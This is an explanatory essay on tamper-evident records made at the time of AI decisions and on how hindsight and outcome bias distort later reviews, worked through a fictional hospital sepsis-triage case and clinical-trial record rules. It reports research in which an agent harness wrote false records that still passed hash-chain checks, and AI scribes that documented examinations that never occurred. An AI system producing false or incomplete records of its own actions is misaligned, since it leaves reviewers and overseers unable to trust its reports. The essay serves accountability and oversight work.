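# Tamper-evident records made at the time of AI decisions, and how to review decisions from them

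## What a record of an AI decision is

An AI decision is an output or action of an AI system that determines or influences what happens to someone or something, with or without a person's approval. Examples include rejecting a loan application and ranking patients by urgency. A decision record is a stored account of one such decision. It covers what the system received, what it produced, which version and settings it used, and what people then did, so that someone who was not there can judge the decision later. Courts and drug inspectors relied on similar records long before AI. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) applied the idea to automated decisions and called it "reviewability". They argued that an organisation should choose what it records about both its technology and its staff so that others can assess individual decisions and the process behind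 them.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI triage tool that reads patients' charts and estimates how urgently they need care. At 02:14 on 3 March, the tool puts a patient's chance of sepsis, an uncontrolled response to infection that can kill, at 4% and recommends routine care. The nurse on duty accepts the recommendation. The patient dies two days later. A review opens 14 months after the death, and by then the model has had two updates.

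The hospital is fictional, but it uses a real kind of technology. Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, a company announcement from May 2026, describes a sepsis monitor that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just cleared.

The reviewers begin by knowing that the patient died, which nobody knew at 02:14. They may have no way of finding out what the nurse could see at a glance, such as the vital signs on the screen or the score at which the tool would have raised an alarm. The model they can log in to and try is also not the one that produced the 4%.

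### Logs, decision records, audit trails and explanations

A hospital that receives a request for "the record" of that night could hand over several quite different things.

It could hand over a log, an ordered series of entries that software writes automatically about events in a system. The triage server's log might hold a line showing that a request came in at 02:14:09 and a score of 0.04 went out. Programmers add such lines mostly to find faults. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes the typical entry as loosely structured text, written wherever the code happens to emit it, with no guarantee that it is complete or protected against changes. The line shows that the server was running that night, but it barely helps a reviewer judge whether 4% was a sensible estimate.

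A decision record would hold what the line leaves out. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), guidance for drug manufacturers, notes that the number 23 is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". Similarly, a reader of the 4% needs to know whether it is the chance of sepsis within six hours or at any time during the stay, which version of the model computed it, and from which blood pressure reading. Under the test in Brandes's *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a record holds enough if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, tell how far anyone may rely on it, re-derive it (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. What the record states must also be true.

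*Brain API* (2026), which describes software that controls what AI agents may do, gives a rough comparison between decision records and a plain log of requests admitted or refused. The system's designers posed six questions that an auditor might ask afterwards. Their decision records contained the answers to all six, while the log contained the answers to two. The designers chose the questions and built the system, so this result is unsurprising. But a reviewer would care about the questions the log could not answer, such as what else the system considered and whether anyone can re-derive the choice.

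An audit trail shows how the record itself has changed. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes clinical-trial rules that many drug regulators share, defines it as data showing the first entry and every later change, with who made it, when and, where applicable, why. The trail should be secure, computer-generated and time-stamped. Suppose the patient's temperature was entered in the chart at 01:50 as 38.9 °C, and somebody changed it to 37.9 on 6 March, the day after the death. The chart now shows 37.9, and only the audit trail shows that the tool was working from 38.9.

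*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the phrase more broadly, for a chronological record of a language model's whole lifecycle, including who approved it and on what conditions. The hospital would want that record too, but the narrower sense is worth keeping separate because a full history of the model would not show that somebody had edited a temperature.

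Someone may also produce an explanation afterwards. An engineer could feed the old chart into the current model and print out which measurements weighed most, but that would explain what a different model does. Even with the March version restored, anyone who writes an account after a death knows what it has to achieve. The account may be honest, but a reader has no way to tell it from a rationalisation. Courts have met this problem too. As Brandes recounts, the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that judges must assess a government agency's action on the grounds the agency invoked when it acted; the agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones. The rule does not bind a hospital, but the reasoning behind it seems to carry over.

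### An unchanged record can still be false

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines common claims about AI agents, including "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." That claim treats several largely unrelated properties as one.

A record is tamper-evident if a later change to it leaves a detectable trace. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) gives a typical definition, which requires later modifications, deletions and gaps to be detectable. The usual means is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, which in practice changes if the data change. A person with access can still alter the record, but the alteration will show. A record is immutable if the system's ordinary controls offer no way to change or delete an entry, though an administrator with extraordinary access may still be able to. The terms are used loosely. Ojewale and colleagues,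 for example, list "immutability" as a requirement and then define it as "tamper evident or read only". *Auditable Agents* (2026) found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches to agent record-keeping that it surveyed.

An entry is accurate if it matches what happened, and sealing and time-stamping it do not ensure that. If the tool read the wrong patient's blood pressure at 02:14, that reading will stay in the log for as long as the hospital keeps the log.

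In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a harness, the program that runs an AI agent and records what happens. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the entry before it. They then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28, correctly, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

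False entries of this kind occur without anyone arranging them. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none involving a real patient, through three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Two of the three recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. On one call the clinician says that an examination would normally come at this point but is impossible, yet the note has a physical-examination section describing the rash. Overall, 31% of the notes contained at least one verified failure, though the figure depends heavily on how strict the checker is. Clinical-trial inspectors' checklist for good data, ALCOA++, lists "contemporaneous" (written when the event happens) and "accurate" as separate qualities, and these notes show how a record can be contemporaneous without being accurate.

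Omissions are even harder to detect, because there is no false entry to find. Zhao proves a small result about this, which can be restated for the triage case using two possible versions of the night. In one, the tool ran once, at 02:14. In the other, it ran again at 02:40 and returned 31%, but that second score never reached the log. The log is identical in both versions and its seal verifies, so no method that reads only the log can establish which night took place. That requires a record somebody else wrote. Builders of such systems sometimes acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal.

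### Four ways the review can fail

The reviewer may judge by the outcome, and a perfect record would not by itself prevent that. The patient died, so 4% looks absurd and the nurse looks careless. Experiments on hindsight find that people who know an ending tend to see it as having been foreseeable. The arithmetic is worth doing here. If the tool's scores are well calibrated, then out of 1,000 patients who score 4%, about 40 do have sepsis, and some of those 40 will die. An occasional death after a 4% score is what a tool that works exactly as intended would produce. A broken tool would produce such deaths too, and one death cannot tell the reviewer which kind of tool this was. (It does not even establish that the patient had sepsis at 02:14. The infection may have set in the next day.)

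The record may never have been made. The tool may have saved the score but not the inputs, or the nurse's click but not the screen the nurse was looking at. Ojewale and colleagues sketch a similar hospital scenario, in which a note-drafting assistant comes under suspicion after follow-up care slips, and the evidence is scattered across vendor documents, configuration settings, tracking tools and email threads. Gaps are also easy to misread. Tallam insists on distinguishing "this record is missing" from "no action occurred here". If the file has no second blood pressure reading, the nurse may not have taken one, or the system may not have saved it. A reviewer who assumes the first could blame a person for a software fault.

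Somebody may have changed the record. A data migration can garble times accidentally, and after a death people have obvious motives to alter records deliberately. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed 100 professionals who manage, build or use algorithmic systems about the effects of record-keeping. According to Brandes's summary, most of those who reported a change in their organisation thought it positive, but some described colleagues adjusting the timing and content of records, or falsifying them. Careful reading often misses alterations. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 agent records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. The best of three AI models flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%.

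Or the record may be gone. If the hospital's servers delete log entries after twelve months, the 02:14 entry was deleted two months before anyone asked for it, without any ill will. Likewise, nobody can run the chart through the March version of the model again unless somebody kept a copy. In an example from Zhao, a storage migration destroys the only log that would have settled a question. The right verdict there is "undecidable", and the loss of the log is a separate finding.

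### What an honest review asks

The question for the reviewers is whether this decision was reasonable, given the information available at 02:14 and the standard then in force.

Reviewers need evidence of both the information available and the standard that applied at the time. The information available means the tool's inputs, the times at which they arrived, and what the nurse could see. A blood test that came back at 03:30 does not count against the 02:14 decision, however damning it looks. Why nobody ran the tool again at 03:30 is a fair question, but it concerns another decision. The standard means the hospital's protocol, the tool's instructions and its alarm threshold as they stood on 3 March. The hospital may have tightened all of these by the time of the review, possibly because of this death, and it would be unfair to hold the nurse to the new version.

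The case also involves more than one decision. The tool produced a score, somebody had earlier chosen the threshold below which a score leads to routine care, and the nurse accepted the result. The threshold could be reckless even if the score was sound. Some of what matters also lies outside any record. Zhao points out that a logged confirmation shows an event in an interface under somebody's account, but not what that person understood. The reviewers will have to ask the nurse, and 14 months of knowing the outcome will have affected the nurse's memory too.

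A decision can be bad even if the record of it is good. A hospital, for example, can keep excellent records of negligent care. Brandes strictly separates the truth of a record from the merits of the decision, and observes that a true and full record of a wrong decision is how a reviewer sees the mistake.

### Who uses these records

That prospect is one reason the parties who want such records want different things from them. Operators, here the hospital and the tool's vendor, use them to find faults and to defend themselves, and their interests can conflict. One or the other is usually the custodian, which holds the records and controls access to them. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on an American Medical Association brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities for clinical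 AI. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the same framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that settle who covers whose losses. Doctors, meanwhile, want protection from liability for AI mistakes, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). A record that separates the tool's output from the nurse's response can move blame from one party to another, so each of them has a stake in which fields it contains.

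The patient's family wants to know what happened and may want to contest the decision. The European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the duty to explain falls on the deployer, which here would be the hospital. The same article places no duty on the company that built the system, which knows its internals best. So the family has to question an organisation that could incriminate itself by answering.

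A court has to settle disputes about the facts, so it needs to know who wrote each entry and who could have altered it. Regulators care more about whether a system behaves acceptably across thousands of patients, so they need records that are kept by default, before anyone complains. According to Zhao, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but after an amendment this year the requirement won't take effect until December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

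Safety investigators want to prevent future deaths. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reports that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, now accepts reports of AI errors from healthcare providers. This kind of work depends on candour, including about near misses, and a nurse who expects a report to be used in court has good reason to write less in it.

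## How knowing the outcome changes a reviewer's judgment

The hospital's reviewers know that the patient died, and they have to judge people who did not know this would happen. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment for about fifty years. Much of the work goes back to three experiments that Baruch Fischhoff ran on students in Israel and published in 1975. A medical journal reprinted the paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

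In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them, while the British commanders knew only how to fight on the plains. The four possible endings were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. The other four groups also read a sentence saying which ending had really happened, with a different ending for each group, so three of the four received a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

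In one run, students who saw only the passage gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while students who were also told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, for 24 comparisons in all. In every comparison, students rated an ending as more likely if they believed it had happened. Both true and false endings raised the ratings, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

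A higher estimate isn't automatically a mistake. As Fischhoff concedes, someone who hears that the Gurkhas won may have learned something about mountain warfare. But that doesn't explain the results of the other two experiments. In one, Fischhoff told students an ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates still rose by 9.2 points. In the other, students who knew the ending had to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had never heard it, and the rise was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8. The guessing task is close to what the hospital's reviewers have to do, which is work out how the night looked to a nurse who didn't know what would happen two days later.

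The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to the passage, the British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students given no ending rated this fact 4.28, those who thought the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. If the patient's chart contains one slightly fast heart rate among forty unremarkable readings, reviewers who know about the death will probably stop at the fast one, and they may find it hard to believe that anyone could have read past it.

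### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

"Hindsight bias" covers at least three effects, which the review *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes. Memory distortion is recalling one's earlier forecast as closer to the truth than it was. Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen. Foreseeability is the belief that one saw it coming, or could have.

All three could occur in the hospital case. The nurse might remember feeling uneasy about the 4% when in fact the nurse had not. One reviewer might decide that the patient was past saving by 02:14, and another that any competent nurse would have spotted the sepsis. The first would conclude that the nurse did not cause the death by accepting the score, while to the second, accepting it would look like negligence.

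Roese and Vohs treat the three effects as levels, with foreseeability building on inevitability and inevitability on memory, though they called the evidence for this sparse. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) describes them as independent effects that can occur alone or together. On either view, correcting one doesn't guarantee that the others will be corrected.

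The memory effect is the easiest to demonstrate. Fischhoff describes another study that began just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. People estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. The researchers could measure the difference only because they had kept the original answers.

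Some of the drift seems to be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an earlier experiment in which people remembered their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, even when they had learned only about other items of the same kind. Their estimates for new items also improved. If this carries over to hospitals, a sepsis course taken after the death could make the nurse better at recognising sepsis but worse at remembering what they thought that night.

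### Blaming the decision for its result

Hindsight bias changes how likely an outcome seems to have been. Outcome bias leads people to rate the same decision as worse because it turned out badly, and it can occur even when everyone agrees on how likely the outcome was. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) isolated outcome bias by telling participants the probabilities.

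In one experiment, twenty undergraduates rated a physician's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In one version of the case the man survived, and in the other he died. The students were told to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the risk was the same in both versions. Across seven such pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

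Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, although they had let it affect their ratings, and one was unsure. Four of the eight also said they had not considered the outcome, but all four had given better average ratings to the decisions that ended well.

Perhaps the students suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, in which case the death would be evidence about the decision. To rule that out, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. The students rated the decision to gamble about 10 points higher, on a scale from −30 to 30, when the gambler won than when he lost. They even gave a lower rating to a man who took a guaranteed $200 if he later found out that the gamble he had refused would have paid $300.

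The hospital experiment had a tiny sample of twenty students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it in a preregistered study with 692 people recruited online, and found that outcomes affected how participants rated the quality of decisions.

### Doctors reviewing doctors

The best-known test of whether knowing the outcome sways experienced professionals as it does undergraduates is *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991). The researchers took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong, which they classified into eight recognised kinds of complication. For each case they wrote a second version that differed only in the severity of the injury, replacing a temporary injury with a plausible permanent one, or the reverse.

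They then divided the originals and twins at random into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study. Each reviewer rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using no checklist, only their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. Because the ratings shifted in both directions, the difference can't be explained simply by worse care in the cases that originally had permanent injuries. Every patient suffered some harm, so the study cannot show how reviewers would have rated the same care after a full recovery. The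 ratings also don't separate hindsight bias from outcome bias, because a harsher reviewer could have thought the injury more foreseeable, or equally foreseeable but blamed the anaesthetist more.

In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) gave 191 Dutch doctors four short cases with a good ending, a bad ending or no ending, assigned at random. For three of the cases, the table gives the percentage of doctors who rated the care as adequate.

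| Case, and the quality of care it was written to show | Bad ending | No ending | Good ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

The comparison is useful because one group was not told the outcome. In the abdominal pain case, hearing of a good outcome barely changed approval of the care, while hearing of a bad one halved it. In the chest pain case, where the care was poor, almost no one approved without knowing the outcome, but about a quarter did when told that the patient had done well. A hospital that opens a review only after a death will never examine cases like this, in which the care was poor but the patient did well.

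Plaum and colleagues also asked the doctors how likely a bad outcome had been. In the abdominal pain case, doctors who weren't told the outcome estimated about 15%, and those told it was bad estimated about 32%. This shows that hindsight bias was present too, and it may explain some of the fall in approval.

In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the ending made no significant difference to the ratings or the probability estimates. Plaum and colleagues suggest that outcomes may matter less when care is excellent, and that the bad ending here was so rare that every doctor recognised it as rare. A nurse's decision to accept a 4% score at two in the morning is probably more debatable than the care in that case, so knowing the outcome may still affect how reviewers judge it.

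A written review may not show that the outcome influenced the reviewer. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 62 supervisors of trainee doctors, mostly family doctors, marked six cases. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a clot in the lung. The trainee makes this omission in both versions of the case, but the patient recovers in one and has a clot and gets worse in the other. Across the six cases, the average mark out of 10 was 6.26 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones; the Dutch pass mark is 6. Yet about 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's reasoning and very few concerned the outcome, so someone reading only the comments would see little sign that the outcome had lowered the mark.

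*A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports on focus groups in which doctors discussed a patient's risk and how to manage it. Halfway through, they learned that the case had ended in suicide, in homicide or without incident. Their preferred plans did not change, but they read the case differently. Those who heard about a homicide began to pick out passages about danger to others that they had given less attention before. The results are preliminary and come from ten participants, but they fit Fischhoff's finding about relevance.

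### How large the effect is, and when it fails to appear

Hindsight bias is modest on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of .17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more probable. They called the effect small and thought the bias might be less worrying than the literature assumed. They estimated that it would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task and the kind of outcome information, and might change none.

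*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effects from 95 studies and reported an average d of .39, with a 95% confidence interval from .36 to .42. The d is the gap between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of .39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of the people who don't. The other synthesis's correlation of .17 converts to a d of about .35 when the groups are equal in size, so the two syntheses roughly agree.

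The average of .39 may not suit a hospital review well. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the length of a river, than for real events and case histories, which suggests .39 is too high for our purpose. The anaesthesiologists' ratings suggest it is too low. If reviewers' opinions follow a bell curve and half of them would approve of the care, a shift of .39 would move about 15% of all reviewers from approval to disapproval. Caplan and colleagues saw about twice that. Outcome bias may have added to hindsight bias in their study, or their cases may have been unusually close calls.

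Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021), repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, and found an average d of 0.60 among 890 participants. *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda et al., 2025) ran the same experiment on 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Its pooled d across all comparisons was 0.12, but the confidence interval in the abstract, 0.07 to 0.37, is lopsided around that figure, so there may be a misprint. The other failure, from 2024, also found no significant difference.

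The meta-analyses cover hundreds of effects, so two failures aren't enough to conclude that the bias doesn't exist. But those failures do make it hard to predict how strong the bias will be in a particular group of people doing a particular task, so subtracting 10.8 points from a reviewer's estimate wouldn't reliably correct it.

Sometimes the bias reverses. Groß and Bayen cite an experiment by Nestler and colleagues in which participants rated a fictitious loss on a risky share purchase as less foreseeable after it happened than before. An older study found weaker hindsight bias in laid-off factory workers than in colleagues who had kept their jobs. The usual explanation is that thinking "I couldn't have seen it coming" protects people from blaming themselves. But other studies have found that bad personal outcomes increase the bias, and Groß and Bayen describe the evidence on such protective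 functions as inconclusive.

If the reversal is real, it matters who gives evidence. An outside reviewer may overestimate how foreseeable the death was, while the nurse, or the engineer who set the alarm threshold, may underestimate it. All of them could be sincere. Averaging their accounts wouldn't reliably cancel the errors, because there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

### A bad outcome is still some evidence

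Reviewers can still take the death into account. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can legitimately inform a judge who doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. It can also show how risky similar decisions are. The mistake is to give the outcome too much weight, and we can estimate how much it deserves with a little arithmetic.

Suppose that 5% of triage tools are defective. Suppose also that a bad outcome follows 20% of the decisions made with a defective tool and 4% of those made with a sound one. (The numbers are invented.) Now take one decision from each of 1,000 tools. Fifty of the tools are defective, and 10 of their decisions end badly. The other 950 are sound, and 38 of their decisions end badly. That makes 48 bad outcomes, of which 10 came from defective tools. Written as Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has occurred:

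P(defect | bad outcome) = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 0.010 / 0.048 ≈ 0.21

One bad outcome raises the chance of a defect from 5% to about 21%. That is a good reason to inspect the tool but not to condemn it, since there is still about a 79% chance that it is sound. A good outcome would have lowered the chance of a defect only slightly, to about 4.2%.

If a second decision, chosen independently of its outcome, also ended badly, the chance of a defect would rise to about 57%. A second bad outcome found by searching for one would not justify that increase, because on these numbers a sound tool that makes 10,000 decisions will have about 400 bad outcomes. Reviewers could tell a sound tool from a defective one by the rate of bad outcomes over many decisions, but to calculate that rate they need records of the decisions that went well.

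The 21% is also a fact about the tool. It doesn't count against the nurse, who had no such evidence at 02:14.

### What a record from the time can correct

A record made at the time of the decision can largely correct the memory part of hindsight bias. If the tool's 4% score, its inputs and the time of each reading are on file, nobody has to remember them 14 months later. If the nurse typed a reason for accepting the score, nothing the nurse later learns about the patient or about sepsis will change what was typed. The record can also correct the opposite error. For example, it may show that an engineer who says nobody could have known about a problem received a warning about it in February.

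A trustworthy record also reduces how much reviewers can infer from the outcome. Without one, a death might reasonably make them suspect that the nurse had dismissed an alarm. If the record shows a score of 4% and no alarm, they have to give up that suspicion.

An account written after the death is a much weaker substitute for a record made at the time, even when its writers have nothing to hide. The students in Fischhoff's second experiment had no stake in the Gurkha war and were clearly told to ignore the outcome, but knowing it still affected their answers. A hospital writing up its own patient's death also knows the outcome, and it has a considerable stake in how the account reads.

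The experiments show fairly clearly that the record will not make the death feel any less foreseeable. Fischhoff's students had the complete passage, Baron and Hershey's students had the exact probability, and Caplan's anaesthesiologists had identical case descriptions. In effect, they all had a perfect record of what the decision-maker knew, and the outcome still changed their judgments. The hospital's reviewers may agree that the tool gave 4% and still feel that it should have given more, or that the nurse should have sensed something wrong.

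Warning reviewers about hindsight bias probably won't help much. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, reports that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct the earlier point of view might reduce the bias. The hospital could have some reviewers judge the decision before they learn the outcome. To do that, it needs a record of 02:14 that it can separate from everything that came afterwards.

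## Record-keeping rules in clinical trials and how well they work

A clinical trial raises much the same problem as the hospital's review. A company tests its own drug and pays the doctors who record the results, and years later a regulator who saw none of it has to decide whether to trust the results. Drug regulators have spent more than thirty years working out what records an outsider needs to make that decision. Their rules refer throughout to the sponsor, which organises the trial; the investigator, the doctor responsible for it at a particular hospital or clinic; and the protocol, the written plan that both must follow.

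### From a memory aid to international rules

In the early 1990s, FDA official Stan Woollen began using the acronym ALCOA as a reminder that inspectors wanted data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Inspectors could often see that a paper record had been altered, for example by a crossed-out number or a line squeezed in later with a different pen, but a changed number on a computer screen looks exactly like an original one.

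In 1997, the FDA issued Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11), which sets the conditions under which the agency accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones. Among other things, the system itself must record when someone creates, changes or deletes an entry, and a change must not hide what was there before.

European inspectors set out their expectations in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023), which covers sources ranging from hospital charts to wearable sensors. By then ALCOA had gained five more qualities and become ALCOA++. The guideline also applies to AI that helps run a trial, for instance by selecting participants, but the agency left any AI-specific requirements for a possible future annex.

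The current international guideline on good clinical practice is E6(R3), the third revision of a text that ICH first approved in 1996. ICH adopted it in January 2025, and it took effect in the EU that July. The FDA issued it as final guidance in September 2025 (Galio, 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*). A second annex, which deals partly with data from routine medical care, takes effect in the EU in January 2027. Part 11 is binding US law, while the European and ICH documents are guidelines that inspectors use to judge trials.

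### The ten qualities

The table paraphrases what the European Medicines Agency means by each quality and applies it to the triage tool's 4% score.

| Quality | What it requires | In the triage record |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies the person or system that produced the data | The acceptance is under the nurse's own name, not a shared ward login |
| Legible | People can read the data in their original context | Reviewers can open the file even if the vendor has dropped the format |
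| Contemporaneous | A person or system captures the data at the time of the observation | The acceptance has the time of the click, not the end of the shift |
| Original | The data are the first capture, or a certified copy of it | The file holds the temperature the tool received, 38.9 °C |
| Accurate | The data correctly represent the observation | The blood pressure belongs to this patient |
| Complete | Nothing needed to reconstruct the event is missing | Any second run at 02:40 is there too |
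| Consistent | Definitions stay the same and entries don't contradict one another | "Chance of sepsis" covers the same number of hours in every entry |
| Enduring | The data stay intact for as long as the rules require | The entry survives two model updates and a change of servers |
| Available when needed | Reviewers can get at the data readily | The hospital can produce the entry 14 months later |
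| Traceable | Every change is visible and, if necessary, explained | The file shows who changed 38.9 to 37.9, and why |

Accuracy is hard to check, because an inspector has to compare the record with something outside it. The agency's standard is also modest. A computerised system should make data at least as accurate as they would be on paper, but the diary studies below suggest that paper records can be very inaccurate.

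Under the guideline, trial designers should also collect all the data the protocol requires and no more, and should generally not fill in fields in advance. The rule against pre-filled fields would matter a good deal in the hospital. If the triage screen opens with "I have reviewed this score" already ticked, the record of every acceptance will be attributable, legible and correctly timed, but it won't show whether the nurse reviewed the score.

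### How an audit trail works

In the hospital case, when someone enters a temperature of 38.9 °C at 01:50, the system stores the value with the field's name, the user and the time. When someone changes it to 37.9 °C on 6 March, the system keeps the first entry visible and adds a second with the old and new values, the user's name, role and organisation, the time and, where applicable, the reason. The European Medicines Agency wants this detail for each field, because a note that somebody changed "page 3" would be of little help.

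The time must come from an external standard, and users must not be able to change the clock on the device they type into. Otherwise, someone could set a tablet's clock back three days and make a late note appear to be on time. Some devices hold entries in local memory until they can reach a server, so the system should keep both the time of entry and the time of saving to let a reviewer see the delay. A delay of two days needs an explanation, unlike one of a few minutes, which may be due to bad Wi-Fi.

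An audit trail is of limited use if people can switch it off. Ordinary users should not be able to do so, and if an administrator can, the system should log it when they do. ICH allows people to modify the trail only in rare circumstances, such as when a participant's personal information has got into the data by mistake, and only if they log the action and the justification for it.

These rules allow honest corrections, because people mistype numbers and leaving the errors in place would make the data worse. ICH asks that a correction identify who made it, give a justification and be supported by source records from around the time of the original entry. Suppose the thermometer's memory shows 37.9 at 01:50. The edit of 6 March then corrects a typing error, which means the triage tool worked from a wrong number. If no such source exists, the only evidence for 37.9 is the claim of someone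 who probably knew that the patient had died when they made the edit.

The European Medicines Agency expects someone to review the audit trail on a planned, continuing basis, focusing on the data that matter most. It suggests looking for missing values, outliers, unauthorised access and entries at unexpected hours. Reviewers should also be able to export the whole trail and search it for patterns across patients and sites. Such a search could show that a nurse recorded forty acceptances in the same minute, which would look abnormal even if each acceptance looked normal on its own.

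Finally, inspectors should get full, direct, read-only access to the system under their own login. Access must be direct so that the organisation under inspection can't choose which pages they see, and read-only so that nobody can later accuse them of altering the evidence. A related rule denies the sponsor sole control of the data. Bregnhøj explains in *Data Governance* that this rule is meant to prevent undetectable changes.

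### Diaries with a hidden clock

The best experimental evidence for these rules is about timing, because researchers could compare what people wrote with when they wrote it.

In one experiment, people with chronic pain had to rate their pain at three set times a day for 21 days. Some used an electronic diary that time-stamped every entry. Others filled in paper cards, kept in a binder that electronically recorded when it was opened. The paper group handed in cards for 90% of the assigned times, but according to the binder's records, they completed only 11% of the assigned entries on time. The binder stayed shut on 32% of the days, yet patients reported more than 90% compliance for those days too. The electronic group completed 94% of their entries on time.

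Some of the paper diaries' shortfall could be due to lateness, since a card filled in an hour after the assigned time would not count. But lateness within the day can't explain entries for days when nobody opened the binder. The time stamp also shouldn't get all the credit for the 94%, because the electronic diary had other features designed to encourage compliance. The experiment measured when people made entries, not whether their pain ratings were accurate.

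Still, the cards were legible and nearly complete, with plausible times, so almost anyone who had only the cards would have believed them. The researchers found the problem because they had a second record that the patients didn't write.

In one study, forty children with asthma measured their peak flow, the fastest rate at which they could blow air out, twice a day for four weeks and copied the readings into a written diary. Neither they nor their parents knew that the meter was storing every reading with its date and time. The diaries contained 96% of the required measurements, but the meters had recorded only 77%. In the first week 56% of diary entries were correct, and by the last week fewer than half were. Some entries were made without any measurement, and others differed from the meter's reading, in one case by 168 litres per minute.

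These families were well motivated, and doctors adjust asthma treatment based on such diaries. The researchers told half the families that accurate recording mattered because the results would guide treatment, but this did not significantly change how often the children used the meter. A hospital that responds to the sepsis death by reminding its nurses that good records matter should probably expect little improvement.

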